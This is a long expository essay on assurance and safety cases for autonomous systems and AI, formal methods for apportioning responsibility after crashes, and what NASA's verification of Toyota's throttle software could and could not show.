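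The claim here is that, once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a demand is independent of B's imperfection. This is much easier to accept than the claim that the two channels fail independently. Difficult demands do not undermine it, because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, and the pessimistic assumption already allows B to fail on exactly the demands that defeat A.

The two numbers come from different kinds of evidence. The one in 10,000 comes from testing. An assessor who sees no failure in about 30,000 demands, with each kind of demand as frequent as in real use, can be 95 per cent confident of this figure, by the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 drivers earlier. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can feasibly support figures down to about this level. The one in 1,000 is a judgement about how much the proof covers, how good the specification is and how far to trust the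 tools. Littlewood and Rushby consider anything from one in 100 to one in 10,000 credible, but they admit nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. I would treat the one in ten million as a disciplined combination of opinions and test results, not as a measurement.

The assessor's opinions can also be linked to each other. If A fails in testing because its designers misunderstood the requirements, she has reason to doubt B too, because its designers worked towards the same requirements. She can allow for such links by accepting a weaker conclusion. If she is 95 per cent confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90 per cent confident that p_B is below one in 1,000, she can be at least 85 per cent confident that the joint failure rate is below one in ten million, however her opinions are linked. Littlewood and another colleague summarised this rule as "multiply the claims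 and add the doubts".

The other solution is to set aside a probability C that something common to both channels defeats them together. The bound then becomes approximately

C + p_A · p_B

Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared causes. With the earlier figures, the total is about one in 99,000. Shared causes account for almost all of this risk, so a better proof would hardly reduce it. Even if B were certain to be perfect, the bound would still be one in 100,000. *Conservative bounds for the pfd*, a related study of two-channel systems, starts from a similarly cautious figure and shows how an assessor can revise it as the system handles more demands without failing.

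The motorway car has the same structure, with the driver as channel A and the stopping function as channel B. If two drivers in 1,000 fail to respond and the stopping function has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, both fail at most twice in a million approaches. But a car that does not detect the roadworks neither alerts the driver nor stops. If this happens ten times in a million approaches, the total is twelve failures in a million, or about one in 83,000, which meets the top claim. If only 95 per cent of drivers responded, the total would be 60 in a million, or about one in 17,000, and the top claim would fail even though the proofs were still valid.

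In the successful version, most of the remaining risk comes from detection. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the car misses no more than one set of roadworks in 100,000, the manufacturer would need a record of about 300,000 sets without a miss. It should probably spend its next million pounds on building that record rather than on more proofs. It also needs evidence about needless stops, because either channel alone can stop the car by mistake, and another driver may hit a car that stops for roadworks that are not there.

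Shared causes are easy to overlook. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost engine power over Europe because the tanks feeding two of its engines had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks and relied on whichever seemed healthier. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby blame a mistaken idea of what made a computer healthy, which had affected the requirements for several parts of the system.

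They conclude that engineers should monitor the claims and assumptions in the safety case, such as how much fuel each tank should hold, because the aircraft can be in danger even when each component meets its own requirements. For the motorway car, this would mean recording how long customers take to respond and comparing that with the ten seconds in the model.

### What certifiers would examine

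So far, everyone who answers for part of the case works for the manufacturer. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with regulations, which they call a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Researchers can establish what a proof shows, but someone with legal authority has to decide whether it is enough to certify the system.

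The framework divides an autonomous system into three layers. The lowest contains reactions, such as the continuous adjustments that keep a car in its lane. Above it is a layer of explicit rules, such as the traffic code. The top layer contains general principles, such as protecting life, for situations that the rules do not settle. The division is useful because different evidence suits each layer. Engineers can test and simulate the reactions, and they can try to prove that the software follows the rules. They may also be able to prove that it applies the principles in a given order of priority, but a regulator or legislature has to choose the order. Fisher and colleagues leave out the question of what makes a decision good.

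They also want certifiers to consider why a system acted as it did. A car may break the speed limit because it has the wrong limit in its memory, or because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Measuring only its speed would not distinguish between the two, but a proof about the decision-making software might.

"Verified Models and the Allocation of Responsibility and Authority between People and Machines" is less convincing on responsibility. It says that responsibility passes to the human when a self-driving car has a failure in a dangerous situation or meets a safety dilemma. That may describe current practice, but the driver is likely to have the least time to act in these situations. Under the assurance view, nobody should be allowed to transfer responsibility this way without evidence that the person receiving it can act.

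Fisher also took part in a 2024 workshop that led to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues' *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026). Six years after the certification framework, the report still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Its case studies show how much besides proof is involved. In one, engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robotic arm that grasps debris in space. They checked some by proof and others with monitors that watched the system while it ran. The monitors detected faults the engineers had introduced on purpose, but tests on a physical arm revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation.

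In another project, engineers built a safety case for a drone that inspects mines and has to find its own way back if it loses its signal. They listed the hazards, such as hitting the walls or starting a fire, and combined laboratory tests with simulations. In a hospital triage project, clinicians wrote the rules that the software uses to suggest diagnoses, and a clinician makes the final judgement. Engineers can verify that the software applies such rules correctly, but the clinicians have to judge whether the rules are medically sound.

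### Ethics and responsibility at York

Researchers at the University of York have tried to extend assurance beyond physical safety. In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Burton, Habli and colleagues described three problems with autonomous systems. Designers cannot completely specify what they want the system to do, the usual conditions for blaming someone may not be met when it causes harm, and victims may struggle to get compensation. A proof helps at most with the first problem, and only after somebody has written a good specification.

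The ethics argument by Porter and colleagues has a more ambitious top claim than a safety case. It claims that using a system in a certain setting is ethically acceptable, which they take to mean that no one affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it. Their example is a robo-taxi service that runs from a city's main railway station. The developer would list each group's expected benefits and remaining risks, and how the service limits its members' control over their own lives. Passengers might get cheaper journeys, while pedestrians share the risk of a collision without getting a ride. Engineers can supply evidence about the risks, but the people affected are supposed to help write and check the case, and someone has to judge whether the benefits, risks and limits on control are fairly distributed overall.

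No proof could establish that. A developer could also use the word "reasonably" to dismiss inconvenient objections, which is one reason to involve the people affected. Porter and colleagues present the argument as a structure for deliberation and leave responsibility to a separate argument.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, provide much of what that argument would need. They break down the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" by asking who A is, what O is, and which kind of responsibility is meant. The kinds include causal responsibility, moral responsibility, legal liability and the responsibility that comes with a role. They draw the answers as a map of people, organisations, machines and events. On their account, a machine can cause harm and have tasks but cannot have legal or moral duties, so the map of an accident can never end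 with the machine.

The map is most useful before an accident, when people are assigning roles. A role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable for the person who has it, and compatible with that person's other duties. Porter and colleagues mention drivers who must agree, when they switch on a self-driving mode, to take over immediately on request, even though they often have too little time to do it well. The duty is clear but not achievable, so the manufacturer should not have assigned it. Whether the motorway driver's duty is achievable depends on the trial. The assurance case therefore has a definite place for showing that responsibility matches ability, with evidence that others can check.

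Naming a duty holder does not settle in advance who is to blame. Suppose the head of driver research ran a careful trial, and a later software update made the alert quieter. Drivers now take longer to respond, and one crashes. She has to explain what her trial showed and why the claim about drivers is no longer true. But under the conditions Porter and colleagues set out, she deserves blame only if she helped to cause the crash, could have acted differently, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. If nobody told her about the update, she probably does not meet these conditions. The manager who approved it without asking whether it affected the trial is more to blame.

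### Whether the argument can be trusted

AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, with full safety cases as the eventual goal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases.

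Safety cases have gone badly wrong in older industries. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, had endorsed the work without checking it properly.

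The assumption that the aircraft was safe is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage this bias because their writers set out to show that a system is safe. She wants engineers to look instead for ways it could be dangerous. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to keep attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues note that authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected this idea.

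A more modest remedy is to give somebody the job of attacking the argument. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, describes one version of this, a dissent report. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case, the training team has to reply, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. This should catch some errors that the writers of the safety case would miss. But the dissenter and the reviewers work for a company that wants to train the model, and it is too early to know how often any of them will stop a run.

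Sign-off can also become a ritual. Engineers call the result "paper safety", and a case that nobody opens again after approval is "shelf-ware". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk, provided engineers start it when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They object that safety cases for AI have mostly concerned tests on a finished model. Aircraft engineers test whether an engine survives a bird strike, but their argument that the engine is safe also depends on the decisions they made while designing it.

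This answer is sensible, but it describes a good safety case without showing that companies will write one. A regulator could discourage neglect by attaching consequences to the claims. For example, if records from customers' cars showed that fewer than 99.8 per cent of drivers were responding in time, the manufacturer would have to switch the function off until it had corrected the argument.

There is little direct evidence that safety cases, or these ways of improving them, prevent accidents. Serious accidents are rare, and industries that adopt safety cases usually change other things too. After Piper Alpha, for example, Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator, so it is hard to tell how much of any later improvement came from the safety cases.

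Better evidence exists about auditors who depend on the companies they audit, though it comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists randomly selected some factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution.

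Regulators could copy the arrangement for safety cases by choosing the reviewers themselves and charging all manufacturers a fee to pay for them. I think the experiment is a strong reason to do so, but the benefit may be smaller for safety cases. A second inspector can catch an auditor who lied by repeating a pollution measurement, but a second reviewer who disagrees about whether five claims are enough to support a sixth shows only that the question is difficult. Also, many of the people who understand the newest systems well enough to judge them work for the companies that build them.

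## Whether shares of responsibility can be calculated

An assurance case names who answers for each claim, but when a car crashes, several of those people may have contributed, and so may the driver. An insurer or a court may want to know how much each contributed. Computer scientists have devised formulas to calculate this. To use one, an investigator builds a formal model of what each party could have done, adds a record of what each did, and calculates a figure for each party.

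### Counting the changes that would have mattered

Most of these formulas build on the legal but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works well when one driver runs a red light and hits another car, but it fails when there were more causes than were necessary for the outcome. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single voter could have changed the result, so the test implies that nobody caused the victory.

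Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), ask instead how much else would have had to change before the act made a difference. They define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If no set of changes would make it decisive, the degree is 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, and only then would one more vote decide it. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. Had the candidate won by 6 votes to 5, k would be 0, and each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1.

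Six degrees of 1 add up to 6, so these figures are not shares of a total and cannot be used to divide damages. They can also differ from legal responsibility. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw stones that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either stone alone would have broken it. Each has a degree of 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern point out that under a standard principle of American tort law, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another also caused the damage. If Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full price from Suzy.

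The formula is less controversial in engineering, where a low degree of responsibility is often desirable. If three components are working and any one of them can satisfy a requirement alone, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of any two.

### What the agent believed and what the alternative cost

The degree of responsibility is calculated as if all the facts were known, but people act without knowing all of them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by their probability. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks his own rifle is as likely as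 any other to be the live one, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, also count what the agent would have had to give up. They consider a man who could have saved someone else only by dying himself. His doing nothing made the death certain, but few people would blame him. Compared with a given alternative, the blameworthiness of an act for a bad outcome is

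δ · (N − c) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the act made the outcome than the alternative would have, and c is the extra cost of the alternative, or zero if it cost no more. N is larger than the cost of any option, and a larger N gives costs less weight. If there were several alternatives, the investigator uses the one that gives the highest result.

Suppose a dashboard light warns a driver of a fault in her brakes. The chance of a crash is 5 per cent if she drives home and 1 per cent if she calls a tow truck, which costs £100. If she drives, her blameworthiness for a crash is the difference in risk, 0.04, multiplied by (N − 100)/N, where N sets the weight given to cost. The result is 0.03 if N is 400 and 0.02 if N is 200. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this weight is somewhat subjective. The calculation uses the risk beforehand, so the figure would be the same for a driver who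 ignored the same light and got home safely.

It matters more whose probabilities go into the formula. If the driver was convinced that the light was faulty, then by her own estimate δ was zero, and so was her blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not want to excuse a drunk driver because he thought he could drive safely, or a doctor who missed a warning about a drug because he was too lazy to read it. In such cases they would use the probabilities that the person should have had. This seems right, but what a driver should have known about a warning light is much of what a court has to decide in a negligence case, and no one can calculate her blame with the formula until that is decided.

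Shares of blame are also hard to calculate when a group causes the harm. If many fishermen each have good reason to expect the others to overfish, none could save the stock by holding back alone, so each has a very low degree of blameworthiness when it collapses. Together they could easily have saved it, and the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. A company's engineers might be in the same position if each rightly expected the others to approve a flawed braking system whatever he did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the question of how to divide a group's blame among its members to further research.

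### Dividing responsibility within a group

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, offer a way to make the division, though of responsibility and not of blame. They describe events as a game, a branching tree of choices in which each player may know only some of what the others have done. They then separate three questions about any group of players:

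- *Forward responsibility*: before anyone acts, could this group guarantee that the outcome does not happen?
- *Strategic backward responsibility*: at some point in what actually happened, could the group still have guaranteed this, given what its members knew?
- *Causal backward responsibility*: could the group have prevented the outcome given how everyone else in fact behaved, whether or not its members knew it?

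In each case the group must be as small as possible, with no members it could do without.

In one example, a car accident leaves three people who will die without first aid. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. Beforehand, any three bystanders could save everyone, so all four have the same forward responsibility, 1/4. If the first and third help while the second and fourth walk past, one victim dies. The fourth then has all the strategic responsibility, because she could see that one person still needed help and that nobody else was coming. The second has none, because the others could still have stepped in. On the causal measure, the second and fourth have half each, provided that neither could have changed what anyone else did by helping.

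The fractions come from the *Shapley value*, a method economists devised for dividing the profits of joint work. If the players join a group one at a time, a player's share is the proportion of all possible orders in which his arrival makes the group able to prevent the outcome. *Responsibility and Blame* considers only the smallest set of changes that would make an act decisive. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, this ignores how many such sets there are. The Shapley value takes them all into account, so a player whom many groups need gets a larger share than one whom only a single group needs.

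Baier and colleagues call their approach descriptive and avoid the word "blameworthiness" because they do not analyse values or intentions. They intend the shares only for comparing players within one model, so a driver with a share of 1/4 in one inquiry is not necessarily less responsible than a driver with a share of 1/2 in another.

### A driver and a braking system

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends this approach to actions that succeed only some of the time. Its example is two autonomous cars approaching a snowy junction, but the method works equally well for a driver and an automatic braking system in the same car.

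Suppose that traffic ahead stops suddenly. A driver who is watching the road and brakes will still fail to stop in time in 40 per cent of such cases. The automatic system, if it brakes, fails in 10 per cent. The two failures are independent, and the car crashes only if both the driver and the system fail. On this occasion neither brakes, and the car crashes. The calculation starts with the lowest possible chance of a crash in each of four cases: when both might brake, when only the driver might, when only the system might, and when neither will.

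| Who does not brake | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither (both do their best) | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Driver only | 0.10 |
| System only | 0.40 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The driver's inaction raises the chance of a crash from 0.04 to 0.10 if the system does its best, and from 0.40 to 1 if the system does nothing. Her responsibility is the average of the two increases:

driver: ½ (0.10 − 0.04) + ½ (1 − 0.40) = 0.33

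system: ½ (0.40 − 0.04) + ½ (1 − 0.10) = 0.63

The total is 0.96. The remaining 0.04 is the chance that the car would have crashed even if both had done their best, and Mu and Najib assign it to nobody.

The system's figure is nearly twice the driver's because the system had the better chance of preventing the crash. If engineers improved it so that it failed in only 1 per cent of cases, its figure for the same crash would rise to 0.69. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley values tend to blame whoever contributes more to a joint task. People do expect more of those who can do more, as they expect more of a lifeguard than of other swimmers. But if a manufacturer had to pay compensation in proportion to these figures, it would pay more for each such crash if its brakes were better, although it would probably have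 fewer crashes to pay for.

The 0.63 is also a machine's share of responsibility, so somebody still has to find out whether the fault lay with the engineers who designed the system, the garage that serviced it or a manager who approved a bad update.

### One crash, several answers

The driver's 0.33 depends on when the model starts. The calculation assumed that she could have braked with a 60 per cent chance of success, which is true a few seconds before the crash. If the model starts one second before the crash, she can no longer reach the pedal in time, so nothing she does changes the chance of a crash. That chance is 0.10 if the system does its best and 1 if it does nothing. Her responsibility therefore falls from 0.33 to 0, and the system's rises from 0.63 to 0.90.

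Most people would prefer the earlier start if she was reading a message, because drivers have a duty to watch the road, and the later one if she was watching and a lorry shed its load in front of her. The mathematics is equally valid for both. Choosing between them means applying a rule about what drivers owe to other people, and that rule affects the answer even though it isn't in the formula.

The list of agents matters just as much. In a simpler version of the crash, either the driver or the braking system alone could have prevented it with certainty, and the method of Baier and colleagues gives them half each. But the modeller might treat the braking system as two agents, a sensor supplier and a software supplier. If both suppliers' parts were faulty, both would have had to work for the system to stop the car. Of the six orders in which the three agents can join a group, each supplier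 makes the group able to prevent the crash in only one, when the other supplier joins first and the driver last. Each supplier therefore gets 1/6, and the driver gets 2/3.

The driver's share has risen from a half to two thirds, although she did nothing different. *Responsibility and Blame* assigns her a degree of 1 in both models, while the braking system's degree of 1 becomes 1/2 for each supplier. A lawyer for the manufacturer would have good reason to prefer the model with more suppliers, and to prefer the Shapley value to the older formula.

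Disputes about norms can arise over modelling details that look purely factual. Suppose that Suzy's stone reaches the bottle just before Billy's would have hit it. In a model that records only who threw, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the modeller also records whose stone hit, Suzy's degree becomes 1 and Billy's 0. Suzy's returns to 1/2 if the modeller excludes, as unreasonable, the possibility of Billy's accurate throw missing. Baier and colleagues would hold both equally responsible. They compare the case with two assassins who shoot at the same person, neither knowing of the other, and say that morally and legally we would hold both responsible even if one bullet arrived first. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) reviews a version of the theory that explicitly takes into account what is normal. It is more honest to state the norm than to hide it in a choice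 of variables, but the modeller still has to decide whether it is normal for a driver to rely on her brakes.

Even a model without people requires such choices. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) divides responsibility for a failure among the states of a system, which could help an engineer decide what to repair. Its optimistic and pessimistic versions of the calculation can give different results for the same failure. In the optimistic version, only states that the system passed through can have responsibility.

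### Responsibility as unexplained uncertainty

The formulas so far are mainly for explaining a particular event. A designer deciding what role to give an operator needs to know how much difference the operator will make on average. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure for this purpose. They ask how much uncertainty about the system's actions would remain for someone who knew everything that the automation had measured, concluded and recommended. In their model, any remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The human's causal responsibility is the ratio

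Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

Z is the system's final action. H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. The bar again means "given". The ratio is 0 if the automation's outputs fully determine the action and 1 if knowing them does not reduce uncertainty about it.

Consider a driverless shuttle that waits for a remote supervisor's decision before every crossing. The computer recommends "go" half the time and "wait" half the time, and the shuttle does whatever the supervisor chooses, so he has full authority. In practice he goes against the recommendation once in a thousand decisions, equally often in each direction. Somebody who cannot see the recommendation can only guess whether the shuttle will go, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For somebody who can see it, the remaining uncertainty is

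−0.001 · log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 · log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits

The supervisor makes every decision but has about 1 per cent of the causal responsibility. If he overruled the computer in one decision out of ten, the figure would be 47 per cent, so his share of responsibility is not simply the proportion of decisions he changes.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to fire to an operator. The operator's share of responsibility depended mostly on how well she and the system could each tell targets from non-targets. When the system was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, a rational operator relied on it so much that her responsibility fell below 20 per cent, and it was close to zero when the system was more than three times as sensitive. Her responsibility was higher if she and the designers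 disagreed about how serious different mistakes were, because she then had reason to ignore good advice. It was the same whether she had to approve each shot or could only stop it, since she had the same information in both cases.

The best argument for calculating responsibility is that it can show, before anyone uses a weapon, that the operator would have almost no influence on it. Governments have promised to keep a human in the loop when machines use lethal force, but a human in the loop is not necessarily in control. Designers could then give the operator an independent source of information, or stop claiming that she is in control. If they do neither, she may take the legal blame for decisions that she hardly affected.

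However, a low figure is a warning that needs interpretation. Suppose that the shuttle's supervisor checks every crossing on his own cameras and agrees with the computer because it is right. If the computer never makes a mistake, he never overrules it, and his measured responsibility is zero, the same as if he accepted every decision without checking. If he ignored the computer and tossed a coin, his measured responsibility would be 100 per cent. The weapon analysis excludes this kind of behaviour by assuming that the operator is rational and knows how good the automation is, but real operators may not meet either condition. To distinguish a supervisor who checks from one who doesn't, a tester could feed the computer false readings and see whether the supervisor notices.

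Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. The measure needs probabilities that stay stable over time, so it does not suit a system whose operator is still learning. It also ignores how long a decision takes, which matters a great deal for braking. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates the model on a simple automated system with one type of failure and presents this as an initial step. The model assumes ideal behaviour, so experiments are needed to find out whether it also predicts what real people do, a question Douer and Meyer (2019) raise in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*.

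### Teams of people and AI systems

Many recent AI systems handle easy cases themselves and pass the difficult ones to a person. Qi and colleagues propose rules for such teams that do not use shares. The rules compare each bad outcome with what would have happened if people had made every decision. In one of their case studies, essay grading, an error is *avoidable* if the AI system gives an essay the wrong grade and a teacher would have given it the right one. Responsibility then goes to the AI system and to whoever designed the mechanism for flagging difficult essays. If the teacher would have made the same mistake, the error is *inevitable*. The teacher is then responsible if the system flagged the essay, and the system and the designers are responsible if it did not.

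The rules are easy to apply once someone knows what the teacher would have done. They also hold designers responsible for an unflagged essay even when flagging it would have changed nothing, on the ground that a trustworthy system should ask for help. That standard is sensible, but the rule for flagged essays is hard on the teacher, because it holds her responsible for an error that, by definition, she would have made anyway. If no competent teacher could have judged the essay correctly, "ought implies can" suggests that she deserves no blame for the error.

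Other researchers have tried to model when the person will step in. *An Entropy-based Framework for Hybrid Coalitions in Game Theory. Part I* (2026) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a person's past choices in a situation differ from an AI system's. It can use the result as the probability that the person will intervene, and the model then needs no separate data about interventions. But a supervisor may disagree with a system and still let it proceed because she is busy or assumes that its choice is better, and disagreement does not show which of them is right.

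People's knowledge is difficult to represent even in small models. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) finds that counterfactual responsibility, when adapted in the obvious way to people with incomplete information, conflicts with intuitions about who is responsible.

When AI agents delegate to one another, investigators may not have a list of the parties involved. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gives a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's software to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records only that the second agent made the call, not who started the task or that the software was chosen along the way. The paper proposes measuring the fraction of actions for which investigators can recover the complete chain, and says that tracing who caused an outcome across such chains "remains largely open". Calculating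 shares from an incomplete log would be misleading, because leaving out one party can change everyone else's share.

### Using the numbers

Supporters of calculation can reply that people who judge responsibility without a formula make the same choices less openly. An expert witness who calls a driver "mainly responsible" has also decided which events to consider and what the driver could have done, perhaps without telling the court. To use a formal model, the witness must write these assumptions down, and the other side can change one and recalculate. A formal model also treats like cases alike. Mu and Najib prove, for example, that two agents who contribute equally to an outcome always receive equal responsibility. They also show that checking statements about these figures by computer is no harder than usual for models of this kind, so an inquiry need not rely on calculations done by hand.

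These are real advantages, but the formula gives consistent results only within a single model. Two investigators who apply it to different models of the same crash can reach opposite conclusions, and a jury that sees a figure with two decimal places may believe the matter is scientifically settled.

Even if everyone agreed on the model, a causal share would not be a share of blame. Suppose the shuttle supervisor, whose share is 1 per cent, sees a child on the crossing and approves "go" anyway. He deserves severe blame despite his low average influence. He alone could have stopped the shuttle on that occasion, so his degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's formula is 1. Conversely, the driver mentioned earlier who had an unforeseeable seizure has a large causal share but is not to blame. Ordinary judgements of responsibility do not simply follow causal influence either. *AI-Induced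 Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which people held a person more responsible for a mistake if the teammate was an AI system than if it was another human.

Investigators can avoid most of the false precision by calculating the figure under every model that a reasonable person might defend and reporting the range. For the driver who did not brake, the two starting times give a range from 0 to 0.33. Nobody could fairly read a percentage of blame from that range, but a court can learn from it that her responsibility depends on whether she should have been watching the road a few seconds earlier. The court can decide that question using evidence such as the time on the message she was reading.

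## What a clean verification result shows about who was at fault

After many crashes, there is no message whose time can be checked, and the only witness is the driver, who says that the car sped up by itself while she was braking. Blaming her because engineers searched the car's software and found nothing wrong is an argument by elimination. It works only if the search would have found any fault in the software, and if the software and the driver were the only possible causes.

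### How far a clean result should change an investigator's mind

Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a machine fault caused the crash. Engineers analyse the machine with a method that would expose such a fault 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. They find nothing. In 1,000 crashes like this one, a machine fault would have caused 200, and the analysis would expose it in 120 of those. The other 80 would get a clean result, along with the 800 crashes that the machine did not cause. After a clean result, the chance that a machine fault caused the crash is therefore 80 in 880, or about 9 per cent.

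This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the probability of a machine fault beforehand and d is the probability that the analysis would expose it, then

P(fault | clean result) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The 60 per cent figure usually applies only to faults that the engineers' model can represent. Engineers modelling a program, for instance, may assume that the memory chip stores data correctly. If half of all possible faults lie outside the model, the analysis exposes 60 per cent of the other half, so d is 0.3. Of the 200 crashes that the machine caused, 140 now get a clean result, and the chance of a machine fault after a clean result is 140 in 940, or 15 per cent.

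Better mathematics would not solve this problem. A perfect proof that exposed every fault inside the model and none outside it would leave a probability of 100 in 900, or 11 per cent, which is worse than the 9 per cent from the mediocre method that covered everything.

The step from "not the machine" to "the driver" also needs checking. Suppose the investigator began with a 50 per cent suspicion that the driver pressed the wrong pedal, 30 per cent that something else was the cause, such as a floor mat trapping the accelerator, and 20 per cent that the machine was. If the clean result lowers the machine's share to 9 per cent, the driver's rises to 57 per cent and that of other causes to 34 per cent. Suspicion of the driver rises by only seven points because the software search provides no evidence about the floor mat. If the driver did press the wrong pedal, she caused the crash, but whether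 she deserves blame may depend on how the manufacturer placed the pedals.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real crash, but an investigator who uses a clean result as evidence against a driver is making an assumption about each one. The most famous dispute of this kind was largely about how much the search had covered.

### NASA's search of Toyota's throttle software

From the 2002 model year, Toyota's Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the engine. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer used the readings to open the throttle, the valve that let air into the engine. Some Toyota owners reported that their cars had accelerated when they didn't want them to, and in 2010 members of Congress asked the American road safety regulator whether the electronics could be the cause. The regulator asked NASA's engineers to investigate, and NASA reported their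 findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

The regulator received about 427,000 complaints across all makes of vehicle between 2000 and 2010. Of these, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Complaints increased when the subject was in the news. Many of the Camry drivers said the brakes had not worked, but mechanics typically found no fault in the brakes or throttle afterwards. NASA never obtained a car that would repeat the behaviour.

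The software team spent about four months on one version of the program, for the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. They used several commercial tools that look for suspicious patterns in code, built simulations of the main functions, and applied a model checker called SPIN, whose inventor, Gerard Holzmann, was on the team. NASA explains in the software appendix that the engineers would ideally have checked a model of the whole throttle system against a claim such as "the throttle is never wide open unless the driver has fully pressed the accelerator". That would have required a realistic model of everything in the car that sends signals to the software. Toyota did not have one, and the team had no time to build one. The engineers instead checked the six parts of the software and electronics that seemed most likely to contribute to unintended acceleration.

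| Part | What the engineers tried to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt masking | Two tasks cannot change shared data at the same time while one has locked it | Verified |
| Pedal learning | The computer never treats a released pedal as pressed | Inconclusive |
| Sensor input | The computer never confuses two formats of sensor reading | Potential issue |
| Motor drive chip | The throttle does not stay wide open unless the chip's inputs demand it | Verified |
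| Port register input | The stored brake-light and gear signals do not stay different from the switches | Verified |
| Pulse-width modulation | The computer correctly times the power it sends to the throttle motor | Potential issue |

The pedal learning function works out which sensor voltage corresponds to a released pedal, because this voltage can drift as parts age. If the voltage changes too much at once, the function stops learning. A released pedal could then count as pressed by about five degrees, or 13 per cent of its range, so the claim was false in the team's models. But Toyota's tests of this function used about 35 input signals, most of which NASA could only approximate. The engineers recorded the result as inconclusive and used it to plan tests on real hardware.

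The claim about sensor input held only as long as every task in the computer finished on time. Toyota's engineers answered that the necessary delays were unrealistically long and that a mix-up would do no harm. NASA accepted that all the potential issues depended on unrealistic delays, and could not connect any of them to unintended acceleration. Every function the team managed to time used less than a tenth of the period available, which gave some evidence about delays. But the timing tool examined one task at a time and could not show what happened when many tasks competed for the processor.

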